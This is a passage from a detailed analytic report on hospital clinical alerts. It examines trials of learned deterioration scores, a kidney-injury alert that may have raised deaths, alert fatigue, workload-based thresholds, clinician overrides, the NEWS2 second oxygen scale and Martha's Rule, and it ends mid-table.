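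The trial also found possible harms. With visible alerts, the adjusted odds were 24% higher for an emergency resuscitation call, 20% higher for starting dialysis, and 30% higher for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure. These results depend on the same kind of adjustment as the mortality result, so anyone who doubts the benefit because of the adjustment has a similar reason to doubt the harms.

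Two other trials of learned scores had weaker results. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis studied 571 patients, sending alerts to the rapid response team for one group and withholding them for the other. With the alerts, 17.8% of patients were transferred to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without, though hospital stays were shorter (8.4 days against 9.4). If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error for the difference in transfer rates was roughly six percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in New Jersey, where the alerts also went to the rapid response team.

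The second trial, which the Korean paper cites, displayed a commercial score's risk trends to staff without requiring a response, and outcomes did not improve. The Korean researchers cite the score's modest accuracy (AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73) and the pandemic as reasons. But their own hospitals also displayed a score without requiring a response, and the benefit they reported came from a nonrandomized comparison. Study design may therefore explain at least part of the difference in results.

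None of these trials tested a triage score in an emergency department, so their results may not apply there.

### A kidney alert that may have done harm

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested whether a simple warning helps patients with this condition. A fixed rule triggered the alert when creatinine rose by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to one and a half times the lowest value of the past week. The trial randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six Yale New Haven hospitals to visible or silent alerts. A visible alert popped up whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. It suggested a set of tests, and the prescriber could turn it off for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis.

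The alert changed care slightly. For example, 38.4% of patients with visible alerts had intravenous fluids ordered within a day, compared with 34.8% of those with silent alerts. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts and 20.9% of those with silent alerts had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

The results differed between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with visible alerts died (59 of 379), compared with 8.6% of those with silent alerts (33 of 386). That is about 26 more deaths than expected. The researchers had planned to examine each hospital separately, but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results.

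Three findings suggest the harm was real. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The death rate with silent alerts matched the hospitals' rate two years earlier, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of death was still 58% higher with visible alerts (95% interval 8% to 131%).

There are also good reasons to doubt that the alerts caused harm. Since overall deaths were equal, any grouping that makes the alert look harmful in some hospitals must make it look helpful in the rest. At the teaching hospitals, 7.9% of patients with visible alerts died, compared with 9.0% of the others. Anyone who accepts the harm at face value should take that apparent benefit almost as seriously. Wilson and colleagues also examined possible causes, including extra fluids, drugs, the type of clinician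 and the number of other alerts, but none explained the deaths. They regard the result as a hypothesis for further research.

Wilson and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the trial that alerts can affect patients' welfare. The ethics boards had thought this unlikely, so they let the researchers enrol patients without consent. An alert can draw a doctor away from a sicker patient, or prompt unnecessary treatment because doing nothing feels risky. When hospitals weigh the burden of false alerts, they should therefore count possible harm to patients as well as staff time.

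### Adding an alert and taking one away

All of these studies tested adding an alert to existing care, but none tested raising or canceling a fixed trigger because a learned score is low. That change would affect different patients from those affected by an added alert.

| | Score is high | Score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule fires | Alert with or without the change | Suppression removes the alert |
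| Fixed rule does not fire | Adding the score creates an alert | No alert with or without the change |

A trial of adding a score to the rule mainly measures what happens to patients in the lower left of the table, whom the rule missed. Patients in the upper right, with a dangerous measurement and a low score, trigger the rule's alert in both arms of the trial. Even a perfect trial in which adding the score halved deaths would therefore not show whether those patients would be safe without that alert.

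The CONCERN score rises when nurses check a patient more often. If a comfortable patient's potassium comes back at 6.4 in the middle of the night, the nurses will have had no reason to check more often, so the score could stay low until the laboratory calls. The CONCERN trial supports acting on a high score, but it did not test using a low score to cancel the laboratory's call.

The closest evidence on removing an alert comes from trials that kept alerts silent in the comparison group. In the kidney trial, prescribers who opened the record of a patient in that group saw no warning, and those patients did no worse overall. Based on the 95% interval for the difference, hiding the alert led to at most 1.4 additional bad outcomes per 100 patients. Many hospitals might accept that risk to avoid an alert that interrupts a median of seven clinicians per patient.

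Applying this result to critical potassium calls would be a mistake. A margin of 1.4 per 100 is very wide when the bad outcome is a cardiac arrest. Doctors can also lower potassium quickly, whereas they have no proven treatment that reverses most kidney injury, so a missed potassium call could do the patient much more harm than a missed kidney alert. Finally, the kidney alert was new, but staff who have relied on telephone calls about potassium for years may have stopped checking for themselves. Withdrawing those calls could therefore do more harm than never having introduced them.

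The evidence that fixed triggers help patients is limited. The Korean paper cites a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of trials and similar studies) that found no consistent benefit to patients from combining early warning scores with rapid response systems. A hospital could reasonably argue that it should not have to prove that changing a trigger is safe when nobody has proved that the trigger helps patients. That argument has some force for a NEWS2 trigger of 5, which fires often and is usually wrong. But the failure to find a consistent benefit across many different systems does not show that a particular alert does nothing, especially for the few patients who need it.

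Hospitals could use Gallo and colleagues' method to study their own fixed limits. A laboratory that phones the ward about potassium above 6.0 could compare patients at 6.0 with patients at 6.1, who are almost equally ill but trigger a call. The result would help a hospital decide whether to raise the limit slightly for everyone. To justify raising it only for patients with a low learned score, the hospital would need to make the same comparison among those patients alone, and it would have far fewer of them.

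## How clinicians' responses change as alerts multiply

Hospitals often justify removing an alert by arguing that clinicians will respond better to those that remain. Clinicians who get too many alerts, or too many false ones, may become less likely to act on a true one. This is called alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue when the alerts come from bedside monitors. If it happens, a false alert does harm beyond the time it takes to dismiss, and the hospital should include that harm in *C* in the threshold formula. That would strengthen the case for letting a learned score suppress alerts.

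A high override rate doesn't show that this is happening, because clinicians ignore alerts for different reasons.

### Why clinicians ignore alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms of alert fatigue. With desensitization, people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. With overload, they have too much information, and too little time or attention, to pick out the alerts that matter. Clinicians may also reasonably disregard an alert because they have learned that it is usually wrong or repeats what they already know. These three explanations predict different patterns of response.

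| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Desensitization | Response to an alert falls over months of exposure, although its accuracy and the number of other alerts stay the same |
| Overload | Response to true alerts falls when many alerts arrive together and recovers when fewer do |
| Reasonable disregard | Staff ignore the kinds of alert that are usually wrong and still answer the reliable kinds |

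To learn why clinicians stop responding to an alert, researchers need each clinician's responses over time, the number of alerts competing for attention, and an independent judgment of whether each alert deserved a response. The reason matters because a new design might help if clinicians have stopped noticing the alert, but it won't help if they have good reason to ignore it.

Doctors can have good reason to ignore an alert and still harm patients by doing so. If 2% of alerts of one type are true and look just like the other 98%, a doctor who sensibly ignores that type will miss the true ones too.

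### What researchers count as fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for definitions of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one had a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

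Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on how clinicians engage with alerts. This improves on counting overrides, because a doctor who correctly dismisses a useless alert no longer counts as fatigued. The researchers say that their definition still needs testing. It is also hard to apply in a hospital where staff have had an alert for ten years, because there is no baseline from before they tired of it. And because the fall must be sustained, the definition would miss overload that lasts only an hour on a night shift.

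Override rates can be misleading. In one study, warnings about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. General fatigue should have produced similar override rates for every type of alert. Doctors may instead have underestimated the danger these warnings described, in which case stating it more clearly could help more than cutting the number of alerts.

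Staff can also ignore alerts without feeling fatigued. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said of the hospital's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

### Alarms at the bedside

Much of the worry about fatigue comes from bedside monitors, which sound far more often than anything else on a ward. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, or about 41 per hour for each occupied bed, and staff acted on 5% of them. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* found only 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day on four units, so rates vary widely between hospitals. A NEWS2 trigger of 5, counted at every measurement, would have produced about 0.4 alerts per patient per day in Birmingham, less than 1/2,000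 of the alarm rate in the busier intensive care unit.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Physicians who reviewed the alarms judged that 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward had not called for any action. The researchers measured how the time nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms varied with the number of needless alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

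| Needless alarms in the past two hours | Estimated response, intensive care | Estimated response, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the delay was concentrated in the slowest responses. As needless alarms increased from fewer than 30 to 80 or more, the time within which nurses answered three-quarters of alarms rose from 18 minutes to 58. The median response time in the raw data fell slightly, from 9.8 minutes to 8.3.

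These results could reflect alarm fatigue, but nurses reasonably discounting alarms that are usually needless would explain them at least as well. A nurse who has heard 80 needless alarms from one child has good reason to expect the next to be needless too. Slower responses to a different child's alarms would be better evidence of fatigue. The study was also too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were.

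A later study by the same group suggests that nurses do distinguish urgent alarms from others. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, they took 1.2 minutes to respond when the alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes otherwise. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which looks like ordinary tiredness. If that increase compounds, nurses take about three times as long to respond after eight hours as they do at the start.

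*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% were technical alarms, for example from a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm alarms for severe problems and 132 seconds for milder ones. The researchers estimated that another 100 alarms an hour would add less than one second to the response time for severe alarms but about 21 seconds for milder ones. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most important alarms when they are busy. However, the researchers could not tell which alarms were true, and staff who confirmed an alarm did not necessarily help the patient.

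### Reminders on the screen

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization and overload among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts for vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, about 30% less for each additional reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed the early peak and later decline in acceptance expected from desensitization. Patients seen late in the season had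 probably been vaccinated elsewhere, which could explain the decline.

If acceptance falls by 30% with each additional reminder, extra reminders can eventually reduce the total number that clinicians accept. With *n* reminders per visit, the total is proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three and 0.84 for five. The peak is close to three, and the median clinician in the study already received 3.2. Given the statistical uncertainty, the peak could be between about two and five.

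That calculation assumes that the reminders caused the lower acceptance. But the study compared clinicians with one another, and those with more reminders may also have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. Clinicians who received more *drug alerts* per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which suggests such hidden differences because overload should have made them less likely to accept.

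Other studies cited by Ancker and colleagues had mixed results. Doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which supports desensitization. A review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In a study of warfarin, a blood thinner, experts judged which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts arriving at the same time. This is better evidence of overload than a raw override rate, because it concerns alerts that deserved a response.

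Override rates can also improve without any change in behaviour. At one children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug interaction alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose they had received 100 alerts and accepted seven. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would still accept seven, and the override rate would fall to 86%. *Alert to Action* has the same problem. It reports that the share of sepsis alerts acted on at 14 Ochsner Health hospitals rose from 8.7% to 12.2% in six months while the number of alerts fell. A 29% drop in alerts would produce that rise even if staff took no additional action.

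### Setting a threshold by workload

Hospitals can also set an alert threshold by starting from the number of alerts that staff can answer. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools*, did this for four fixed rules, using 683,617 admissions to 11 Australian hospitals. They drew a precision-recall curve for each rule, plotting its positive predictive value (precision) against its sensitivity (recall) at every possible trigger, and then added lines for different workloads.

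The position of these lines follows from counting correct alerts in two ways. If there are *A* alerts and *E* events per 100 patient-days, and each event has at most one alert, the number of correct alerts is both positive predictive value × *A* and sensitivity × *E*. Therefore

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *E* ÷ *A*.

For a fixed number of alerts, this is a straight line through the origin, steeper when staff can handle fewer alerts. The hospital picks the line that matches its staffing and sets the trigger where the curve crosses that line. In slides explaining the method, *Using workload indicators to evaluate patient deterioration early warning tools* (2024), van der Vegt suggests 2 alerts per 100 patient-days for an emergency team that covers a whole hospital, 6 for a senior doctor with 20 to 30 patients, and 12 for a ward's own nurses and doctors.

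Comparing rules at similar sensitivity or alert volume makes it easier to tell whether a rule produces few alerts because it predicts well or because its threshold is high. At the level for calling the emergency team, NEWS2 produced 2.2 alerts per 100 patient-days, compared with about 1 for two Australian rules that were roughly 41% less sensitive. Raising the NEWS2 trigger from 7 to 9 would bring its sensitivity close to theirs, with fewer alerts and a much higher positive predictive value. A hospital can test a learned score by setting it to produce as many alerts as the current rule and checking whether it finds more of the patients who deteriorate.

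The result depends heavily on how the hospital counts alerts. In Birmingham, a NEWS2 trigger of 5 is just within the senior doctor's capacity if only the first score of each day counts. If every score counts, it produces three times as many alerts as van der Vegt suggests even for the ward team. The suggested capacities come from a review of how hospitals had set up their alerts, so they don't show how many alerts it takes before staff begin to miss true ones. They also don't measure what patients need, so if the threshold probability would produce more alerts than staff can answer, the hospital has a reason to hire staff as well as a reason to raise the trigger.

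### How more alerts can reach fewer patients

The hospital in the earlier worked example has 100 deteriorations in 10,000 patient-days, with independent errors. We assume staff can answer 600 alerts in that time, or 6 per 100 patient-days. When there are more alerts than that, staff answer as many as they can without knowing which are true. The last two columns show how many deteriorating patients they reach at this capacity and at half of it.

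| Arrangement | Alerts | True alerts | Reached, capacity 600 | Reached, capacity 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 555 | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| Either fires, answered in no particular order | 1,053 | 88 | 50 | 25 |
| Either fires, likeliest alerts answered first | 1,053 | 88 | 71 | 55 |
| Suppression | 305 | 57 | 57 | 56 |

With a capacity of 600, adding the score detects 28 more deteriorations, but staff reach ten fewer patients. This can happen even if nobody is tired or inattentive. More alerts help only when staff answer more true alerts in total. Here, true alerts rise from 60 to 88, so if staff answered all 60 before, the score helps only if they now answer more than about 68% of the 88 (60 ÷ 88).

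The best argument for suppression is also in the table. If staff can answer only 300 alerts, suppressing the rule's alerts when the score is very low lets them reach 56 patients instead of 32. If they can answer 600, they can already answer every alert from the rule, so suppression only means they reach three fewer patients. A hospital that wants to suppress alerts because of fatigue therefore has to show that true alerts are going unanswered now.

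Even then, the hospital may not need to suppress any alerts. If staff first answer the alerts most likely to be correct (those where the rule and score agree, then those from the score alone), they reach almost as many patients as with suppression at the lower capacity and more at the higher one. This is a best case, since staff can't wait to sort a day's alerts before responding, but using the score to set each alert's urgency would provide some of the benefit.

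### Retiring rules, pausing repeats and changing the recipient

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that were never useful. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that the sepsis alert at a children's intensive care unit in Michigan fired more than twice as often as desirable. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts, and alerts kept repeating if a nurse had not completed a form correctly. Hospitals can fix faults like these by changing the alert rule, without estimating any patient's risk.

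A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units supports this approach. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) limited drug interaction alerts to combinations considered high-risk. Patients then received 12% fewer of these combinations, relative to the number of drugs given (95% interval 5% to 18%). However, only five of the units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four were getting them for the first time, so the overall result doesn't show how much doctors gained from seeing fewer alerts.

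Pausing an alert after it fires can silence repeats. In the New York study, 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats, so silencing those repeats would have lost about one acceptance per 1,000 alerts. For reminders the figure was 88%, so silencing repeats would have lost many more acceptances. A pause also can't make a poor alert accurate. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), a simulated eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

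Making alerts less intrusive can also make clinicians less likely to respond. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to interruptive reminders than to passive ones, and suggests spacing reminders further apart or limiting them to two or three per visit. Sending alerts to other staff first may only shift the work to them. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* warns that filtering NEWS2 alerts before they reach doctors is a large mental burden for ward nurses and coordinators. Filtering can still be worthwhile if the hospital employs people for that job, as Kaiser Permanente does.

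These remedies work best on alerts that are frequent and often useless, so they are poorly suited to critical potassium results. The Spanish hospital that counted its critical values had only five or six a day for potassium across all its patients. Even if a score could safely cancel half of the calls reporting them, staff would have about three fewer interruptions a day, which is too few to change much about how they respond to everything else.

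## Clinician override of alerts and thresholds

A doctor who takes a call about a potassium of 6.4 can decide that the patient needs no treatment. Hospitals rely on such overrides to correct mistakes made by both fixed rules and learned scores. Clinicians can dismiss an alert, change the threshold for one patient in advance, or escalate when no alert has fired. If a score wrongly cancels an alert, the patient depends on somebody escalating without one.

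### Dismissed alerts

Researchers have studied overrides most closely in prescribing software, which warns about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. In one audit of outpatient care, prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers checked the patients' records for 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of those 600 appropriate.

That average combines types of alert with very different results. Prescribers overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney-function alerts, but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital looking only at override rates would have thought the two types equally useless, and might have retired a kidney alert that prescribers were usually wrong to dismiss.

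Other audits also found that the share of overrides judged appropriate varies by type of alert. PSNet (2019) summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related suggestions at a large teaching hospital were appropriate. The share also varies between hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that it ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts alone, so a hospital has to audit its own overrides.

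Reviewers sometimes judge an override appropriate because the alert's limit is too crude. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate. In most of these, the patient's kidney function had only dipped or fluctuated below the drug's limit. In the same study, 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the kidney alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, so a few prescribers can largely determine a hospital's override rate.

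Even the clinicians who override alerts most often may usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* sampled drug interaction overrides from the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates, and reviewers judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Many of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

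Doctors also follow alerts that they should have dismissed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 200 alerts that doctors overrode and 182 that they did not. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override (about 85%) were irrelevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the hospital's other alerts may have been relevant more often.

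A hospital therefore cannot tell from the override rate alone whether staff were right to dismiss alerts. If 10 of 100 alerts are true, an override rate of 90% could mean that staff accepted all ten true alerts or that they accepted ten false ones and missed every true one. To find out, the hospital has to review a sample of both accepted and overridden alerts. This is harder for deterioration alerts than for prescription alerts. A reviewer can check a dose against a guideline, but a patient may have stayed well after a dismissed alert because the doctor was already treating them.

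There seem to be no comparable audits of overridden alerts from learned scores. The nearest recent evidence is a 2026 survey of intentions, *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, which covered 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. It classed 26.8% as tending to trust AI too much, 41.0% as balanced and 32.2% as resistant. Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override. But nurses who distrust the alerts may report more fatigue, and nobody checked whether the alerts nurses meant to override were wrong.

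### Making an alert hard to dismiss

If clinicians keep dismissing an alert that is usually right, the hospital can make it difficult to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians in 2006 and 2007. The alert warned about combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which greatly increases the risk of bleeding. One group of clinicians got what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group got the hospitals' usual intervention from a pharmacist.

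The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts with the block and 13.5% of the 148 without it. But the ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The same board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so clearly better that withholding it would be unethical.

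The study counted it as a success when a doctor abandoned a dangerous drug combination, but also when a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed. Its measure of success also left out bleeding, so the result does not show whether the block did more good than harm.

Four delays in 194 alerts is a rate of about 2%, for a drug interaction that Strom considered one of the very few shown to matter. The prescriber's order also makes it certain that the patient is about to receive both drugs. A deterioration score is much less certain. In local testing at Stanford's threshold of 65, only about one alert in five was correct, so a hard stop based on such a score would obstruct care for many patients who were not deteriorating.

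### The second oxygen scale in NEWS2

Some patients with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, a condition called hypercapnic respiratory failure. They often live with low oxygen levels, and giving them too much oxygen can make them retain more carbon dioxide. Doctors therefore aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92%, which would score 2 or 3 points on the ordinary NEWS2 scale. *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) includes a second scale for these patients.

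| Oxygen saturation | Points on the ordinary scale | Points on the second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 |
| 97%, breathing air | 0 | 0 |
| 97%, receiving extra oxygen | 0 | 3 |

(Receiving extra oxygen adds another 2 points on either scale.)

Changing the scale can lower a patient's total from 7 to 4, so the patient gets a nurse's assessment instead of an emergency response. It can also trigger an alert for a patient who is getting too much oxygen. In both cases a clinician shifts the limit, as a learned score might.

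The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) restricts the second oxygen saturation scale to patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure confirmed by a blood gas test, during this admission or an earlier one. A "competent clinical decision maker" must choose the scale and record the decision in the patient's notes, and staff must cross out the other scale on the chart. The College acknowledges that hospitals often use the second scale for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) who have no evidence of carbon dioxide retention, and that staff commonly don't document the decision.

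In *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019) used records from 251,266 admissions to five English hospitals to calculate the effect of using the second scale. For the 1,394 admissions with documented hypercapnic respiratory failure, the table shows how well each scale predicted death within 24 hours of a vital signs measurement.

| Trigger | Sensitivity, ordinary scale | Sensitivity, second scale | Positive predictive value, ordinary scale | Positive predictive value, second scale |
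|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.7% | 80.9% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 73.9% | 60.1% | 4.6% | 5.3% |

These figures imply that the second scale avoids about 94 false alerts for each true alert it loses at a trigger of 5, but only about 33 at a trigger of 7. A NEWS2 trigger of 5 in Birmingham implies a ratio of 86 or more, so by that standard the exchange is marginal at 5 and poor at 7. The comparison is rough because Pimentel and colleagues counted only deaths and treated every set of vital signs separately.

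The second scale performed even worse in patients it was not meant for. Among 48,898 admissions with a diagnosis, such as COPD, that put the patient at risk of the condition, it reduced sensitivity by five to six percentage points and did not significantly reduce workload. Using it by mistake in patients without that risk could have doubled the workload for a slight gain in sensitivity.

The second scale is meant to predict risk accurately, but it also discourages staff from giving too much oxygen, a benefit that comparing predictions cannot measure. Studies also disagree about which patients the scale should be used for. *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* cites a study of 2,600 emergency patients with COPD in which prediction was best when the second scale was used for all of them, not only those with confirmed carbon dioxide retention.

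The second scale has a sound medical reason behind it, but it still loses about one in ten of the true alerts at a trigger of 5. A hospital that wants a learned score to shift limits therefore still needs to count the true alerts that a shift would lose, even when it has good reason to expect that an alert is false.

### Calling criteria that doctors alter

The College also lets clinicians set an individual NEWS2 trigger for a patient after assessing them, and advises recording it with the treatment plan. Australian hospitals similarly let clinicians adjust the limits on single vital signs that trigger a call to the medical emergency team, a common name there for a rapid response team. For example, a doctor might raise the heart rate limit for a patient whose known rhythm disorder keeps the pulse high.

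Doctors alter medical emergency team calling criteria for a small share of patients. Baylis, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) found in *Frequency of and associations with alterations of medical emergency team calling criteria* that 5.1% of 14,159 patients admitted through a Melbourne emergency department had altered criteria. Alterations are much more common after a patient has crossed a limit and the team has been called. *The Epidemiology of Emergency Calls in a Tertiary Emergency Department* reports that staff changed the blood pressure limit after 42.67% of emergency calls for admitted patients in an Australian emergency department.

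Patients with altered criteria tend to do worse than others. Baylis and colleagues found that, after adjustment, patients with altered criteria had 3.87 times the odds of dying within 72 hours (95% interval 2.08 to 6.70) and 1.97 times the odds of an unplanned transfer to intensive care (1.17 to 3.14). Monash Health's literature review *Modifications to MET Call Criteria* (2024) summarises two studies of patients who had already had a rapid response call. In both, patients with altered criteria were more likely to die in hospital and had no fewer repeat calls.

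These results do not show that altering the limits caused the deaths. A doctor has no reason to alter a limit for a patient with normal vital signs, so patients with altered limits were probably sicker to begin with, in ways that statistical adjustment may not capture. One study in the Monash review supports this explanation. It found higher mortality among patients whose altered criteria were "more conservative" than the standard ones. If that means the team would come sooner, the alteration can hardly have caused the deaths, and doctors presumably made it because they had recognised that these patients were in danger.

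In *Modifications to rapid response team (medical emergency team) activation criteria*, Chinthamuneedi, Phaltane and colleagues (2023) followed 271 patients with altered criteria at a hospital in Toowoomba, Queensland. Of the patients who later crossed their new limit, 93.3% had an adverse event, compared with 3.8% of those who did not. The researchers conclude that altering the criteria harms patients.

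The comparison cannot support that conclusion. Patients who cross a more extreme limit are sicker than those who do not, whether or not anyone has altered the limit. The researchers also counted delayed treatment on the ward as an adverse event, and a patient who passes the standard limit and later the altered one has almost by definition waited longer for the team.

The 3.8% is more informative. The published percentages imply that about 60 patients crossed their altered limit and that about 8 of the other 211 (3.8%) had an adverse event. Under the standard criteria, the team might have seen some of those 8. But there is no way to tell how many had crossed the standard limit, or how many would have had the same event even if the team had seen them.

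The most reassuring study in the Monash review covered 430 inpatients in Melbourne on one day. Doctors had altered the criteria for 26 of them, always to allow more extreme measurements, and none went to intensive care, had a cardiac arrest or died in hospital. With only 26 patients, the true rate of these events could still be as high as 13%.

A better study would follow patients whose measurements fell between the standard limit and the altered one, and compare them with similar patients whose limits were unchanged. Hospitals would need the same comparison for a learned score that raised limits. They cannot cite doctors' alterations as proof that raising limits is safe, because the studies of those alterations do not show whether they were safe.

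A learned score would also lack some of the safeguards of a doctor's decision. The doctor has usually examined the patient and knows why the measurement is abnormal. Baylis and colleagues suggest that some changes to alert limits should also involve a consultant, more frequent vital signs or a referral to intensive care. A patient with a raised limit would then get closer attention to make up for the fewer alerts. If a low score raises the limit, the patient may have fewer alerts and also be monitored less closely.

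Wards can weaken a trigger without changing its threshold by measuring vital signs less often. *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* found eight units that decided case by case how often to measure some patients' vital signs, sometimes less often than NEWS2 requires. A pulse that passes the limit between measurements triggers nothing. If a hospital has nurses take measurements less often when a patient's score is low, it has in effect relaxed the fixed rule as well.

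### Escalating when no alert has fired

The Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale turns a nurse's concern about a patient into a number. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (Zhao, Zhao and Liu, 2024) describes how the nurse rates features such as facial expression, skin colour and gaze from 0 to 2, with a total of 5 or more marking the patient as at risk.

The Monash Health review includes a test of this scale on 313 patients at a hospital near Brussels, ten of whom had a serious adverse event within 24 hours. The nurses' ratings identified nine of the ten, and NEWS identified three. The ratings also produced about 22 false alarms, compared with 8 from NEWS. They therefore added two or three false alarms for each extra patient found, far fewer than lowering a NEWS2 trigger adds. But this result is based on only ten events, and the 95% interval for the nurses' sensitivity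 runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, tested how well signs that staff can see and feel at the bedside predict death, using records of 4,581 rapid response calls at a Californian hospital between 2013 and 2018. Eight observations, including jaundice, cold skin, laboured breathing and slow return of colour to a pressed fingertip, predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.704 for NEWS. A simpler version used only altered mental state, laboured breathing, slow colour return and cold skin. Of the 520 patients with none of these signs, 2 died within 24 hours, compared with 116 of the 857 with at least two.

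The study provides little evidence about patients whom NEWS misses, because staff had already called the team for everyone in it and 93% had a NEWS of 5 or more. The researchers also fitted and tested the eight observations on the same patients, whereas the points for NEWS were fixed in advance, which would tend to favour the observations. Still, the study suggests that some important information is at the bedside and not in the vital signs. However well it is fitted, a learned score that uses only vital signs and laboratory results cannot include the temperature of a patient's skin.

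Families notice changes too. Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021, aged 13, after staff failed to act on her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, introduced in response, staff ask patients at least once a day how they are feeling. Patients, families and staff can also call for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding.

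NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the results for the first 19 months.

| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
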